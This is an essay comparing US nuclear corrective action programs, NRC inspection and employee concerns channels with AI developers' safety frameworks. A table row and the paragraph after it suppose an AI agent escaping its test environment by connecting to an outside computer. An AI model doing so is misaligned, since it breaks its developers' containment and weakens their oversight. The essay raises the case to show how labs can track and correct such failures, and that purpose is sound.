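# Nuclear corrective action programs and the safety-conscious work environment as models for AI laboratories

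## Nuclear regulation, AI safety frameworks and the meaning of a procedure violation

The operator of a US nuclear plant uses a corrective action program to record problems, grade them, investigate and fix them, and check that the fixes worked. The program covers breaches of the plant's own procedures as well as equipment faults such as leaking valves. A safety-conscious work environment is a workplace where managers encourage people to raise safety concerns, review those concerns promptly and tell people what came of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees the plants, gives roughly this definition in *Safety Conscious Work Environment*, taking it from a 1996 policy statement.

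Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been writing their own safety rules. They now need to find out when their people break those rules and make sure that someone acts on it. Nuclear operators have worked on the same problem for more than fifty years.

### Who runs a reactor and what the licence demands

The licensee is the company that holds an NRC licence to operate a nuclear plant and is responsible for its safety. Federal regulations apply the word to any "person" whom the NRC authorises to act under a licence (eCFR). The NRC decides who may run a power reactor, inspects how they run it, and penalises those who break the rules. It describes its purpose as protecting public health, safety and security, and enabling nuclear power "for the benefit of society" (NRC, 2026).

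Day-to-day responsibility stays with the licensee. Appendix B to Part 50 of the nuclear regulations sets out eighteen criteria for quality assurance, meaning the planned and systematic steps that provide adequate confidence that equipment will work in service. The licensee may delegate this work to contractors or consultants, but it "shall retain responsibility" for the program. The people who check quality must also have enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety, and direct access to the managers who can act.

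Each operating licence includes technical specifications, which derive from the plant's safety analysis. The categories in the eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* include these:

- Safety limits are bounds on important process variables, and they protect the physical barriers that hold radioactivity in. If the plant exceeds one, the licensee must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, review the matter, and record the cause and the basis for the corrective action. It may not restart until the NRC authorises it.
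- Limiting conditions for operation are the lowest levels of equipment performance at which the plant may run safely. When the plant fails to meet one, the licensee shuts down or takes a remedial action that the specifications permit.
- Surveillance requirements cover the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant is still within its limits.
- Administrative controls cover organisation and management, procedures, record keeping, audits and reporting.

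A licensee cannot loosen any of this alone. To amend its licence it has to apply to the NRC.

The plant's in-house procedures get their legal force less directly. Section 50.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes a list of duties conditions of every power reactor operating licence. One of these duties is to develop a quality assurance program and control changes to it, according to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, and licensees must apply Appendix B to work that affects safety-related equipment. Criterion V of Appendix B requires such work to follow documented instructions, procedures or drawings. So a mechanic who skips a step in a maintenance procedure written by the licensee's own engineers can put the licensee in breach of federal regulation.

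Plants also have practical reasons for using so many written procedures. A pressurised water reactor, the most common type in the US, has about one hundred support systems, according to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*, and nobody remembers the correct settings for all of them. The safety analysis also assumes that crews will test and maintain this equipment in certain ways, and the written procedures contain the instructions for doing so.

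A procedure also gives a second person something to check the work against. Appendix B requires procedures to include acceptance criteria for judging whether important work was done correctly. Someone other than the person who did the work inspects it. At a mandatory hold point, work stops until a designated representative consents. The inspection records identify the inspector and give the result and the action taken on any deficiency. The organisations that approved a procedure normally review changes to it, and the new version has to reach the place where people do the work.

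Some of these requirements may be relaxed. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency's July 2026 proposals included an optional second set of quality assurance criteria beside Appendix B. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes these criteria as performance-based, with requirements graded for different equipment and less NRC oversight of suppliers where appropriate. A further proposal in September would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. According to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), its aims include updating the rules for reporting defects and noncompliance and reducing routine reporting and record keeping.

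The NRC has meanwhile been losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Anyone borrowing from nuclear regulation is borrowing from a system whose rules are being rewritten, though the proposals mostly concern how prescriptive the rules are and leave the licensee's basic responsibility unchanged.

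### How a pressurised water reactor holds its coolant

More than 65% of US commercial reactors are pressurised water reactors, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear 101*. The fuel sits in a steel vessel with a removable lid, called the reactor vessel head. Pumps move water past the hot fuel and around a closed circuit, the primary loop, to a steam generator, where it heats separate water into steam that drives the turbine, according to the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactors*. High pressure keeps the primary water from boiling. The NRC's *The Pressurized Water Reactor (PWR)* explains that the two bodies of water never mix, which keeps most of the radioactivity in the reactor area. The vessel, its head, the pumps and the piping form a pressurised boundary, which is the second of three barriers between the fuel and the outside world. The first is the fuel's metal cladding, and the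 third is the containment, which has concrete and steel walls three to five feet thick. The primary water contains boric acid, which helps operators control the reactor. If heat and pressure crack the vessel head badly enough, water seeps out and evaporates, leaving the acid behind as a deposit. Under the right conditions, that deposit corrodes the steel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

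### AI developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A safety framework is the set of rules such a developer publishes on tests, safeguards and approvals for those models. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, covers most of the history of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere.

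In a typical framework, the developer first describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which the danger is real enough to require new safeguards. It tests the model, typically before release and often during training and after release too. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft and keep users from accessing the dangerous capability. It holds the model back until these safeguards are ready.

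The version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined has two such levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Frameworks also specify who gives approval. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews and approves the descriptions of possible harm that the thresholds are based on.

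The twelve texts differ considerably in their commitments. In December 2025, all of them covered deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven addressed how to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, without which a test can give reassuring results because the testers made too little effort.

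Developers are the first to enforce their own AI safety frameworks. They wrote the frameworks as voluntary promises, overseen by their own boards or by outside reviewers they chose to involve. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from those that do not. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk.

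The two industries still differ greatly. No US agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, or has to authorise a restart after a developer exceeds one of its own limits. A developer can also rewrite its framework without anybody's permission. All twelve texts provide for updates, which is reasonable for a young field, but a company under pressure can therefore change a rule it was about to break.

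### What counts as a procedure violation

A procedure violation is a failure to follow a written safety rule that binds the organisation, whether or not harm results. At a nuclear plant, the rule may be in a regulation, the licence or the plant's own procedures. At an AI developer, it may be in the safety framework or the internal instructions for implementing it.

The main difficulty on the AI side is deciding which statements bind the developer. In an extract that METR reproduces, xAI's framework outlines "thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". It is hard to see how anyone could violate that sentence. OpenAI's text is firmer. It rules out deploying a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, but two honest people could disagree about whether a given release met that standard. Magic, a smaller developer, committed to develop detailed tests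 for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models. An outsider with access to the records could quickly check whether it had done so. The nuclear requirement for acceptance criteria is meant to make rules more like Magic's commitment, although Appendix B also accepts qualitative criteria and many nuclear rules still require judgement.

Four other things are easy to confuse with a procedure violation. The AI examples and the first three nuclear examples in the table are invented.

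| What happened | At a nuclear plant | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure violation | A mechanic signs off work on an emergency pump without the inspection that the written procedure requires. The pump works. | Managers release a model before staff have run the tests that the framework requires. Nobody misuses the model. |
| Accident | A pipe in the primary loop breaks and the core loses its cooling water. | A criminal uses a released model to disable a hospital network, although the developer ran every test it had promised. |
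| Equipment fault | A diesel generator fails to start in a routine test, although the crew maintained it correctly. | A server failure knocks out the filter that blocks dangerous requests. |
| Disagreement over policy | The Union of Concerned Scientists questions an NRC rule that lets reactor applicants reuse test data from federal projects, as FedScoop reports. | A researcher thinks that her company has set its threshold for biological risk too high. |
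| An AI model's own misbehaviour | No true equivalent. The nearest thing is metal that cracks under heat and pressure, as in the vessel head at Davis-Besse in Ohio. | A model under test connects to a computer outside its test environment, though nobody told it to. |

The comparison in the last row is strained. A reactor has no goals, and one could just as well class a cracked alloy as an equipment fault. In both cases, though, the system does something its operators did not intend, possibly while they are all following the rules.

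Real events seldom fit in one row. In March 2002, maintenance workers at Davis-Besse found a football-sized hole in the vessel head. The metal had cracked, acid had corroded the steel, and the plant had come close to losing one of its three barriers. There was no reactor accident, but the NRC fined the operator for the violations that led to the corrosion.

The same overlap is likely with AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment. If the developer's written rules required an isolated network and an engineer left a connection open, the engineer committed a procedure violation and the agent's behaviour revealed it. If the engineers followed the rules, there was no violation, and the rules need to be revised. Retraining the model would not be enough in either case, and the developer can tell which case applies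 only by comparing what the engineers did with what the rules required.

Nuclear operators open a file on a problem before deciding whether it was a fault or a breach of procedure. Criterion XVI of Appendix B, the legal basis of the corrective action program, covers failures, malfunctions, defective equipment and deviations together, so the worker who reports the problem doesn't have to decide either. Disagreements over policy fit the program less well because there may be nothing to repair. They can still be safety concerns, and under the NRC's idea of a safety-conscious work environment, managers should hear those as well.

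Procedure violations are also harder to detect than most of the other items in the table. People notice an accident, and they find a dead generator at the next test, but a skipped test does no visible damage. The people who know about it are those who skipped it, perhaps a colleague in the room, and anyone who later reads the records closely enough to notice the missing result. Some of them may be reluctant to report it because they had a deadline to meet or because they work for the person who set it.

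## The corrective action program, from condition report to verified repair

After someone at a nuclear plant reports a skipped test, the licensee has to decide how serious it is, who should deal with it, and later whether the repair worked. A worn gasket goes through the same program in fewer steps.

### What Criterion XVI requires

Criterion XVI of Appendix B requires licensees to promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", its term for faults and deviations of all kinds. If a condition is significant, the licensee must also determine its cause, act to prevent a repetition, and document the condition, cause and corrective action and report them to the appropriate levels of management. The NRC uses almost the same wording for the storage of spent fuel, in *§ 72.172 Corrective action*.

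Suppose the seal on a pump leaks. If the leak is an ordinary condition adverse to quality, the licensee may replace the seal and close the file. If it is a significant one, the licensee also has to find out why the seal failed and correct the cause.

The criterion doesn't define "significant" or "promptly." Licensees define both in their own procedures, which the NRC inspects. So the licensee decides, at least at first, which of its problems it has to investigate, knowing that a full investigation will occupy several people for weeks.

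Appendix B mainly concerns safety-related equipment, so a lapse in security or emergency planning may fall outside Criterion XVI. The NRC wants licensees to fix those lapses too. Its Inspection Procedure 71152, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), covers every program that a licensee uses to find and correct deficiencies, including "conditions adverse to regulatory compliance" as well as conditions adverse to quality.

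### A report on a missed inspection

The plant, people and dates in this example are invented. On Thursday 26 February 2026, a maintenance crew finishes overhauling an emergency pump, which feeds water to the steam generators if the normal supply fails. The procedure contains a hold point, where an inspector must measure the tightness of the eight bolts that couple the motor to the pump. No inspector comes, but the mechanic signs off the work, the pump passes its test run, and the operators return it to service.

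On Monday 2 March, a planner filing the paperwork notices that the inspector's line is blank. She writes a condition report. At most plants anyone on site can do this, including contractors and security officers. NRC inspectors ask workers whether that is true in practice, and whether a supervisor has to approve an entry first. If approval is required, the supervisor who set the deadline might be able to stop the report.

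The threshold for writing a report should be low. The planner can't tell whether the crew missed the inspection or the inspector forgot to sign, but she writes a report anyway. In it she identifies the pump, the work order number, the blank signature line and the time she noticed it.

Her report goes to the control room first, because the shift manager has to decide at once whether the pump could still do its job in an accident. Engineers call this decision an operability determination. If the pump could not do its job, this plant's technical specifications allow the reactor to run for 72 hours with one emergency feedwater pump out of service, after which the operators must begin shutting the reactor down.

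The flow and vibration readings from Thursday's test were good, and the shift manager judges the pump operable. He is still uneasy about bolts that nobody has measured, so he has a crew take the pump out of service that evening. The inspector finds two of the eight bolts looser than the specification allows. The crew tightens them, the inspector measures all eight, and the operators repeat the test. The pump is back in service at 2:40 on Tuesday morning, about six hours after they stopped it.

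This repairs the pump, but nobody yet knows why the inspector didn't come or whether the same thing has happened to other equipment.

### Grading the report and choosing an owner

Later that morning a screening committee meets, as it does every working day. Managers from operations, maintenance and engineering read the new condition reports, grade them and assign each one an owner. Plants label the grades differently, and the scheme below is a simplified version of a common one.

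| Grade | Kind of problem | Work on the cause | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Significant condition adverse to quality, such as one error that disables both emergency pumps | Root cause evaluation by a team, including organisational causes | Actions to prevent a repetition, then an effectiveness review |
| B | Condition adverse to quality that could easily recur | Shorter evaluation, usually by one person | Actions with owners and due dates |
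| C | Condition adverse to quality with an obvious remedy, such as a worn gasket | A note of what failed | Repair through an ordinary work order |
| D | Anything else, such as a broken light in an office | None | The department deals with it |

The committee chooses grade B, provided engineers can show that the loosened coupling would have held in an accident, which they do on Friday. The maintenance manager becomes the owner and has until 2 April to deliver a cause evaluation. The committee also codes the report "missed verification" so that analysts can later count similar reports.

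Grade A could be justified because the crew skipped the check meant to catch loose bolts, and two bolts were loose. The grade matters because Criterion XVI requires a cause evaluation only for a significant condition. At grade B, this plant evaluates the cause because its own procedure requires it. NRC inspectors may criticise a licensee for a single wrong grade on a significant condition, but for lesser conditions they generally look for repeated errors.

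### Finding the cause and checking other equipment

For a grade A report, a team would reconstruct the sequence of events, list the barriers that should have stopped the error, and ask why each one failed. It would also look at staffing, schedules and what managers had been telling people. At grade B, one engineer from outside the crew spends about two weeks on the investigation.

The engineer learns that the inspector had gone to another job that afternoon, and that the supervisor wanted the pump finished before the end of the shift because the job was already late. The mechanic could close the work order because the plant had introduced new software in November that accepts a blank inspection line. Under the old paper system, a clerk would have sent the form back. If she had stopped at "mechanic failed to follow procedure" and recommended retraining, the software would have kept accepting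 blank lines.

Next she determines the extent of condition. She reads the 214 work orders for safety-related pumps and valves that crews have completed since November and finds three more blank lines. For two of them, the inspectors had taken the measurements but recorded them elsewhere. The third was for a cooling valve that nobody had inspected. She writes a new condition report for it, and the valve passes inspection on 18 March.

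She also checks what nuclear staff call the extent of cause, the other places where the same cause could do harm. She finds that the electrical department uses the same software, though its inspectors have so far signed every line.

### Repair, closure and a second look

The maintenance manager approves three corrective actions. By 10 April he must tell his supervisors in writing that crews must stop at a hold point even when the job is late. By 15 April the planners must start booking inspectors a day ahead. By 30 April the software team must change the program so that only an inspector's login can release a hold point.

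In late April the software supplier asks for another month. Owners can move a due date, but the NRC looks for an evaluation of how the delay affects safety, including any temporary measures. A clerk checks every finished work order by hand until the new software arrives.

The manager closes the condition report on 29 May. The file contains this evidence:

- the inspector's signed measurements for all eight bolts, with the results of the repeated test;
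- the list of 214 work orders and the number of the condition report on the valve;
- the manager's instruction to his supervisors, and two weeks of schedules in which every hold point has a named inspector;
- the record of a trial in which the new software refused to close a mechanical and an electrical work order with blank inspection lines.

Someone from outside the maintenance department reads the file first. She would have rejected an email from the supplier promising delivery in June. Closing a report because work has been promised is a familiar failure in these programs. The owner closes the report because a work order exists, somebody later postpones or cancels the order, and the equipment is not repaired.

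The evidence shows that people completed the actions, but those may have been the wrong actions. The NRC expects licensees to check this with an effectiveness review when the actions were meant to prevent a significant condition from recurring. This plant also does a review for grade B conditions. The actions pass if nobody misses a hold point in the six months after the software change, a test the manager set in advance. On 30 November, quality staff examine sixty work orders and find no problem in fifty-nine. In the other, the inspector released the hold point forty minutes before the mechanic had finished tightening the bolts, so a quality auditor opens a new condition report.

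Twice a year, analysts also count how often each code appears. Reports of missed verification in maintenance have risen from four to eleven in six months, though none is above grade B. Crews could be skipping more checks, or people could have become more willing to report them. An analyst writes a condition report about the rise, and the report's owner has to find out which explanation is right.

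The NRC gives its inspectors similar advice about patterns. Several failures to follow procedures in one area of safety may point to a weakness in one part of the organisation, while failures across several areas may point to a broader problem. A department that reports no problems is also worth checking, because its staff may have set their threshold for reporting too high.

### How the NRC inspects the program

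A US site typically writes several thousand condition reports a year and grades only a handful as significant. NRC inspectors can read only some of them in any depth. Under the version of Inspection Procedure 71152 that took effect on 1 September 2026, they do four kinds of review:

- In their ordinary inspections, they spend 10 to 15% of the time checking that the licensee has noticed problems, entered them, graded them properly and acted on them.
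- Twice a year, they look for trends, for which the NRC budgets 20 to 24 hours per site.
- Each year, they examine seven to nine selected issues in depth, in 90 to 110 hours.
- Every three years, a team that generally has two members assesses the program as a whole, in 64 to 81 hours.

Inspectors compare the problems they find with those in the licensee's records, which is probably the simplest and most useful check. A fault that plant staff overlooked, or knew about but never recorded, casts doubt on the program as well as the equipment.

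The trend review also covers problems that plant staff record and then come to tolerate. Inspectors look for decisions to use defective equipment "as is", relaxed acceptance criteria, shrinking safety margins and repeated work orders for the same item. For some issues, the team that inspects every three years looks back at least five years, concentrating on damage that builds up with age, such as boric acid deposits. The NRC added reviews of long-standing problems in 2003 after the Davis-Besse incident, where staff had written condition reports about such deposits for years.

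The NRC colour-codes inspection findings by safety significance, from Green (very low) and White (low) up to Yellow and Red. Michael King, the agency's executive director for operations, reviewed ten years of results in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Inspectors had made 972 findings under Procedure 71152, more than under any other procedure, and only 12 were White.

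### Non-cited violations

The NRC's Enforcement Policy gives licensees another reason to use the corrective action program. Inspectors normally treat a violation of low significance as a non-cited violation if the licensee enters it in the program, restores compliance within a reasonable time and did not break the rule wilfully. The violation still appears in a public inspection report, but the NRC doesn't send a formal notice of violation, and the licensee doesn't have to reply formally or pay a penalty.

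Minor violations rank below these. The licensee must still correct them, but inspectors usually leave them out of their reports. King notes that the NRC can escalate even a minor violation if the licensee fails to correct it or committed it wilfully.

The arrangement is sensible, because a plant that expected a penalty for every small breach would have good reason to stop recording them. But it depends on the program working. If a licensee enters a violation and then does nothing useful about it, the licensee has received lighter treatment just for recording the problem, and inspectors may not find out until someone samples that file.

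In 2026 the NRC extended the same idea to more serious problems. A White finding normally leads to a supplemental inspection. Under the NRC's revised instructions for these inspections, if the licensee identified the problem itself, inspectors instead follow it up as one of the year's selected issues. Inspectors must still challenge the licensee's account of the cause.

### Events that the licensee must report to the NRC

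A condition report normally stays inside the company, where NRC inspectors can read it but the public can't. Two federal rules require licensees to report more serious events directly to the NRC.

Section 50.72 covers urgent notifications, which licensees make by telephone. If a plant declares an emergency, it must call the NRC immediately after notifying state and local authorities, and within an hour. It has four hours to report that it has begun a shutdown required by its technical specifications, or that the reactor's protection system has unexpectedly shut the reactor down. It has eight hours to report certain other conditions, including serious damage to one of the principal safety barriers.

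Section 50.73 requires a written licensee event report, generally within sixty days of discovery. The licensee describes what happened, the cause, the consequences for safety and the corrective actions. The rule covers many of the events in section 50.72 and adds others, such as operating the plant in a condition that the technical specifications prohibit.

In the case of the emergency pump, the engineers concluded that the coupling would have held. Had they concluded that it would have failed, the plant would have been running without a working pump from 26 February to 2 March, longer than the permitted 72 hours. The licensee would then have had to send the NRC a written report by 1 May, whether the screening committee had chosen grade A or grade B. Event reporting therefore limits how much a licensee can hide by grading its problems too low. This limit is weaker than it looks, because the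 licensee's own engineers calculated whether the coupling would have held.

### The dispute over volume

The industry complains that trivial reports clog these programs. If a broken office light and a loose bolt on an emergency pump enter the same queue, managers spend part of every morning on problems like the light. Engineers write cause evaluations that nobody needs, and the backlog makes important reports harder to find.

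The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, proposed a remedy in its guidance document NEI 16-07. Licensees would reserve the formal program for conditions adverse to quality or to regulatory compliance, and let supervisors and the ordinary work system deal with the rest. The NRC has not endorsed the document, but licensees may commit to following it. Procedure 71152 already allows part of this. Licensees can manage ordinary repairs through their work control process, but they must use the corrective action program to track actions meant to prevent a significant condition from recurring.

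More recently, NEI has made the same case about regulation in general. In its recommendations for speeding up NRC reform, it argues that modernised oversight would improve safety by directing resources towards issues that matter for risk. The industry doesn't dispute the need for records, and a draft of NEI's *Corrective Action Processes for New Nuclear Power Plants During Construction* (2009) calls good documentation of problems and corrective actions "imperative".

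Critics reply that nobody can reliably tell which reports are trivial when they first come in. A blank line on a form can look trivial until someone measures the bolts and finds a fault. Analysts also use minor reports to detect trends, and eleven missed verifications are informative together even if each one is minor.

The NRC tells its inspectors that some workers keep quiet because they don't want to add to a workload that is already too high, which supports the industry. Others keep quiet because earlier reports led to no proper repair and they think another would be pointless. This supports the other side, because cutting the number of reports would not help these workers and might persuade them that managers would rather not know.

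The disagreement seems smaller once one separates writing a report from processing it. A plant can accept every report and still spend only two minutes processing the one about the light. The risk in NEI's approach is that minor problems are scattered across places such as maintenance lists, departmental logs and supervisors' notebooks, where nobody counts them together. Inspectors doing the trend review already have to consult records outside the program for this reason. The reform looks reasonable to the extent that someone can still search all the records at once.

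### What the overhaul had changed by December 2026

Criterion XVI still applied to operating plants in December 2026. The NRC had proposed optional quality assurance criteria in July, as part of a package of 17 measures, according to Power Magazine. These criteria appear to have still been pending, although Executive Order 14300 had set a November 2026 deadline for final rules. The NRC completed a rule on reusing test data from federal projects, which FedScoop reported in October, and one on contested licensing hearings, which the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes, but neither concerns corrective action. The September proposal to reduce routine reporting could eventually matter more to plant staff.

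In February 2026, King recommended changes that, together with earlier ones and a companion plan for security, would reduce direct inspection by 38%, from about 2,018 to 1,245 hours per site each year. He based this on the industry's record. Events that could have led to a serious accident had become about 60% rarer in 25 years, and unplanned reactor shutdowns had fallen by roughly half. Congress and the executive order had also told the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens.

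King proposed to abolish the regular team inspection of corrective action programs. None of the 12 White findings had come from it, and inspectors based at the plants were more likely to find significant problems during their daily work.

*Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* objects that this misunderstands the team's job, which is to judge whether the licensee's program works, so that the licensee catches problems before they become White findings. Crowell also wanted that judgement to come from people who don't work at the site every day. His reading of the evidence seems right to me, because a count of serious findings is a poor measure of an inspection designed to prevent them.

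The Commission kept the team inspection but scaled it back. Its decision of 25 March, conveyed to the staff in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), reduced the frequency from every two years to every three, cut the team from four members to two, and limited the inspection to the corrective action program. According to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy), three other subjects became optional in the yearly reviews: how licensees learn from events at other plants, how they audit themselves, and whether anything stops people from speaking freely about problems.

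Inspection hours then fell again. Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), a team had about 250 hours. Obadina and Siwy put the new version at 105 to 121 hours, and by September the NRC had cut this to 64 to 81 so that the team could finish in a week. Averaged over the cycle, team inspection has fallen from about 125 hours a year to about 24. Inspectors based at the plants now examine a larger number of selected issues, which partly offsets the reduction. Counting the trend reviews as well, scheduled time on corrective action has dropped by about a third, from roughly 220 to 146 hours a year.

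The Commission also raised the threshold for putting a violation in a public report. For most safety equipment, a problem must now have actually affected the equipment's performance to be reported. If it only reduced a safety margin and the equipment remained operable, inspectors treat it as minor. The missed inspection of the emergency pump might well have appeared in a public report under the old criteria, as a Green finding and a non-cited violation. It would probably be considered minor now, and the only full account would be in the licensee's own files.

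Crowell approved the new threshold but warned about this effect. An unknown share of the failings that inspectors used to publish will now appear only in the corrective action program, just as the NRC spends less time inspecting it. The drawbacks King lists include missing latent problems and detecting early signs of decline more slowly. He argues that better performance justifies the cuts, though he concedes that nobody can calculate exactly how many inspection hours a given level of performance requires. The plants achieved that performance under heavier NRC inspection, so their record can't show how they will perform with less. The staff aim to complete a first assessment of the changes by December 2028.

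## The safety-conscious work environment and employee concerns programs

The corrective action program can process only what people report. In the invented case of the emergency pump, the planner who noticed the blank line had little to fear from reporting it. But suppose a mechanic on the crew had heard his supervisor say that inspections could wait whenever a job was running late. If the mechanic writes a condition report, the screening committee will read it the next morning and may well assign it to the maintenance manager, who relies on that supervisor to finish work on time, so the mechanic might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

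The mechanic may keep quiet even if nobody would have punished him. When the NRC considered stricter rules in 1997, it quoted an earlier review team's view that the perception of discrimination "may be more important than whether discrimination actually occurred" in setting the tone at work. The NRC uses "discrimination" to mean retaliation against people who raise concerns. Workers judge the risk by what happened to others, so one dismissal that looks like punishment can silence people who never met the person dismissed. The mechanic needs a way to report the problem without going through his managers, and a way to report it outside the plant if he trusts nobody there.

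### What the NRC has expected of managers since 1996

The NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) is a policy statement and creates no new legal duties. In it, the NRC expects licensees to run workplaces where people "are free, and feel free" to raise concerns with their managers and with the NRC. Making people feel free is harder because managers can't order it.

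Much of the advice is about supervisors, who may regard someone who goes over their heads as a "problem employee". The NRC suggests training to prevent that. The training should also cover periods of cost-cutting, when workers may assume that their supervisor doesn't want to hear about a fault that would delay the schedule. The NRC also suggests that licensees reward ideas that improve safety as well as those that save money. Licensees can ask workers whether they feel free to speak and whether earlier concerns were properly answered, and they should act promptly on any problems they find.

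If a worker alleges retaliation, senior managers should be told and should make sure that someone at the right level reviews the facts and, if necessary, reconsiders the disputed decision. A licensee can still discipline or dismiss a worker who has raised a concern if it has a legitimate reason. If colleagues know about the concern, the NRC suggests that managers explain to them why the decision was not retaliation, as far as privacy allows.

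The NRC asks licensees for a "dual focus". Managers should make the normal line work, so that people willingly take concerns to their supervisors. They should also provide other routes that are accessible, credible and effective, because even in a good workplace some people won't be comfortable with the normal one. The agency lists four kinds that licensees have used:

- an open-door policy, under which a worker can go to a higher-level manager;
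- a policy that lets workers take concerns to the quality assurance group;
- an ombudsman program;
- an employee concerns program.

It explicitly does not require any of them. Each licensee decides whether it needs an alternative, based on the size of its workforce, the complexity and hazards of its operations, and its history of allegations. NRC licensees include very small firms as well as power plants, and an employee concerns program makes little sense where everyone reports to the owner.

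The NRC describes itself as a "safety valve" and doesn't want to replace the licensee's own channels, but how far it could insist on this was disputed. *Policy Statement, "Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry"* (Taylor, 1996), the staff paper behind the policy, recounts a 1994 case against Florida Power & Light. The Secretary of Labor ruled that an employer breaks the law if it dismisses a worker for refusing to tell managers about a safety concern that he took to the NRC instead. The NRC's chairman wrote to the Secretary to stress that licensees have the primary responsibility for safety. The draft policy stated that, with narrow exceptions, workers who went to the NRC still had a duty to inform their employer.

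Several commenters thought this would discourage people from contacting the NRC, and the Department of Labor had similar concerns. The NRC deleted the sentence. In the final version, it expects workers normally to tell the licensee before or when they contact the NRC, but doesn't require this. It also warns licensees that it will closely scrutinise complaints from workers whose employers punished them for going straight to the regulator.

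Under the policy's section on contractors, a licensee remains responsible for the environment in which its contractors' employees work. The ban on retaliation also applies directly to the contractor. If a contractor dismisses a welder for reporting a bad weld, the NRC may take action against both companies. When the NRC decides what to do about the licensee, it considers whether the licensee had audited the contractor's handling of concerns, could have prevented the dismissal, and investigated the case itself or tried to obtain a remedy. The NRC suggests covering these matters in contracts, so that the licensee has the right to see the contractor's investigation reports and to direct a remedy.

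### The 2005 guidance

Nine years later, the NRC added detail in *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), which nuclear staff know as RIS 2005-18. It describes a safety-conscious work environment as "expected, although not required by regulation". The NRC called the document a sample of practices that had been effective in some situations, and told licensees that its inspectors would not use the new material to assess their performance. The year before, the NRC had denied a petition for a rule on training managers in this subject.

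The guidance also distinguishes safety culture from a safety-conscious work environment, two terms that people in the industry often used interchangeably. Safety culture is broader and includes following procedures and putting safety before production. A safety-conscious work environment is one attribute of a strong safety culture.

Some of the advice is more practical than the 1996 text. Workers should be able to report concerns during working hours. Managers should take into account whether a worker reported and corrected his own mistake, because punishing him may teach others to hide theirs. Recognizing people who raise concerns is useful, but some of them do not want publicity, such as a picture in the company newsletter. The NRC also recommends interviewing people who are leaving, since they may mention concerns they were not comfortable raising earlier.

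### How an employee concerns program works

An employee concerns program gives workers someone to talk to outside the chain of command. The industry's guide to running one is the Nuclear Energy Institute's NEI 97-05, but no regulation prescribes the design, and programs vary by plant. The hypothetical mechanic's case shows the usual parts of a program in order.

He can walk into the program's office, telephone a hotline or leave a note in a drop box. The office has to be easy to find, but the NRC warns that an overly visible one may not allow discreet visits. The coordinator writes down what he heard, when he heard it and which jobs it concerned. She asks whether he wants her to protect his identity and reminds him that he can go to the NRC at any time.

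She then has to separate the technical problem from the personal one. If the supervisor told crews that inspections could wait, pumps that nobody has measured may be in service, and checking them can't wait for an investigation. She writes a condition report the same day, leaving out the mechanic's name and stating only that maintenance jobs since a certain date may lack inspections. The corrective action program then handles the report. Under NRC guidance, a concern from this channel should get the same checks as any other, including whether the equipment could still do its job and whether the licensee must notify the NRC. Without the report, a fault could be recorded only in a confidential file that no engineer reads.

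The employee concerns program itself is responsible for finding out whether the supervisor gave the instruction. An investigator from outside the maintenance department interviews the crew and compares their accounts with the work orders. The 1996 policy lists independence, resources and protection of people's identity among the things that may affect a program's success. The investigator's independence is limited, because the investigator usually works for the same company as the supervisor. If the complaint were about a senior executive, the licensee would do better to hire someone from outside the company.

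Confidentiality also has limits, and the NRC asks for it only "to the extent appropriate". The coordinator can keep the mechanic's name out of the file, but if only three people heard the remark, the supervisor will start guessing who reported it as soon as someone asks him about it. The investigator can make this harder by interviewing several crews about inspections in general, but she can't prevent it, so a coordinator who promises complete secrecy will eventually break that promise.

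An anonymous note offers better protection but makes the investigation harder, because nobody can ask the writer what he meant. Replying is also difficult. The NRC considers a feedback process most effective when it is flexible enough for an anonymous person to get an answer. For example, he could quote a case number over the telephone.

The coordinator should update the mechanic if the investigation takes longer than expected, and again when it ends. She can tell him that the licensee checked the equipment and changed its instructions to supervisors, though privacy may prevent her from saying how it disciplined the man he complained about. If he thinks the answer is wrong, a good program lets him appeal.

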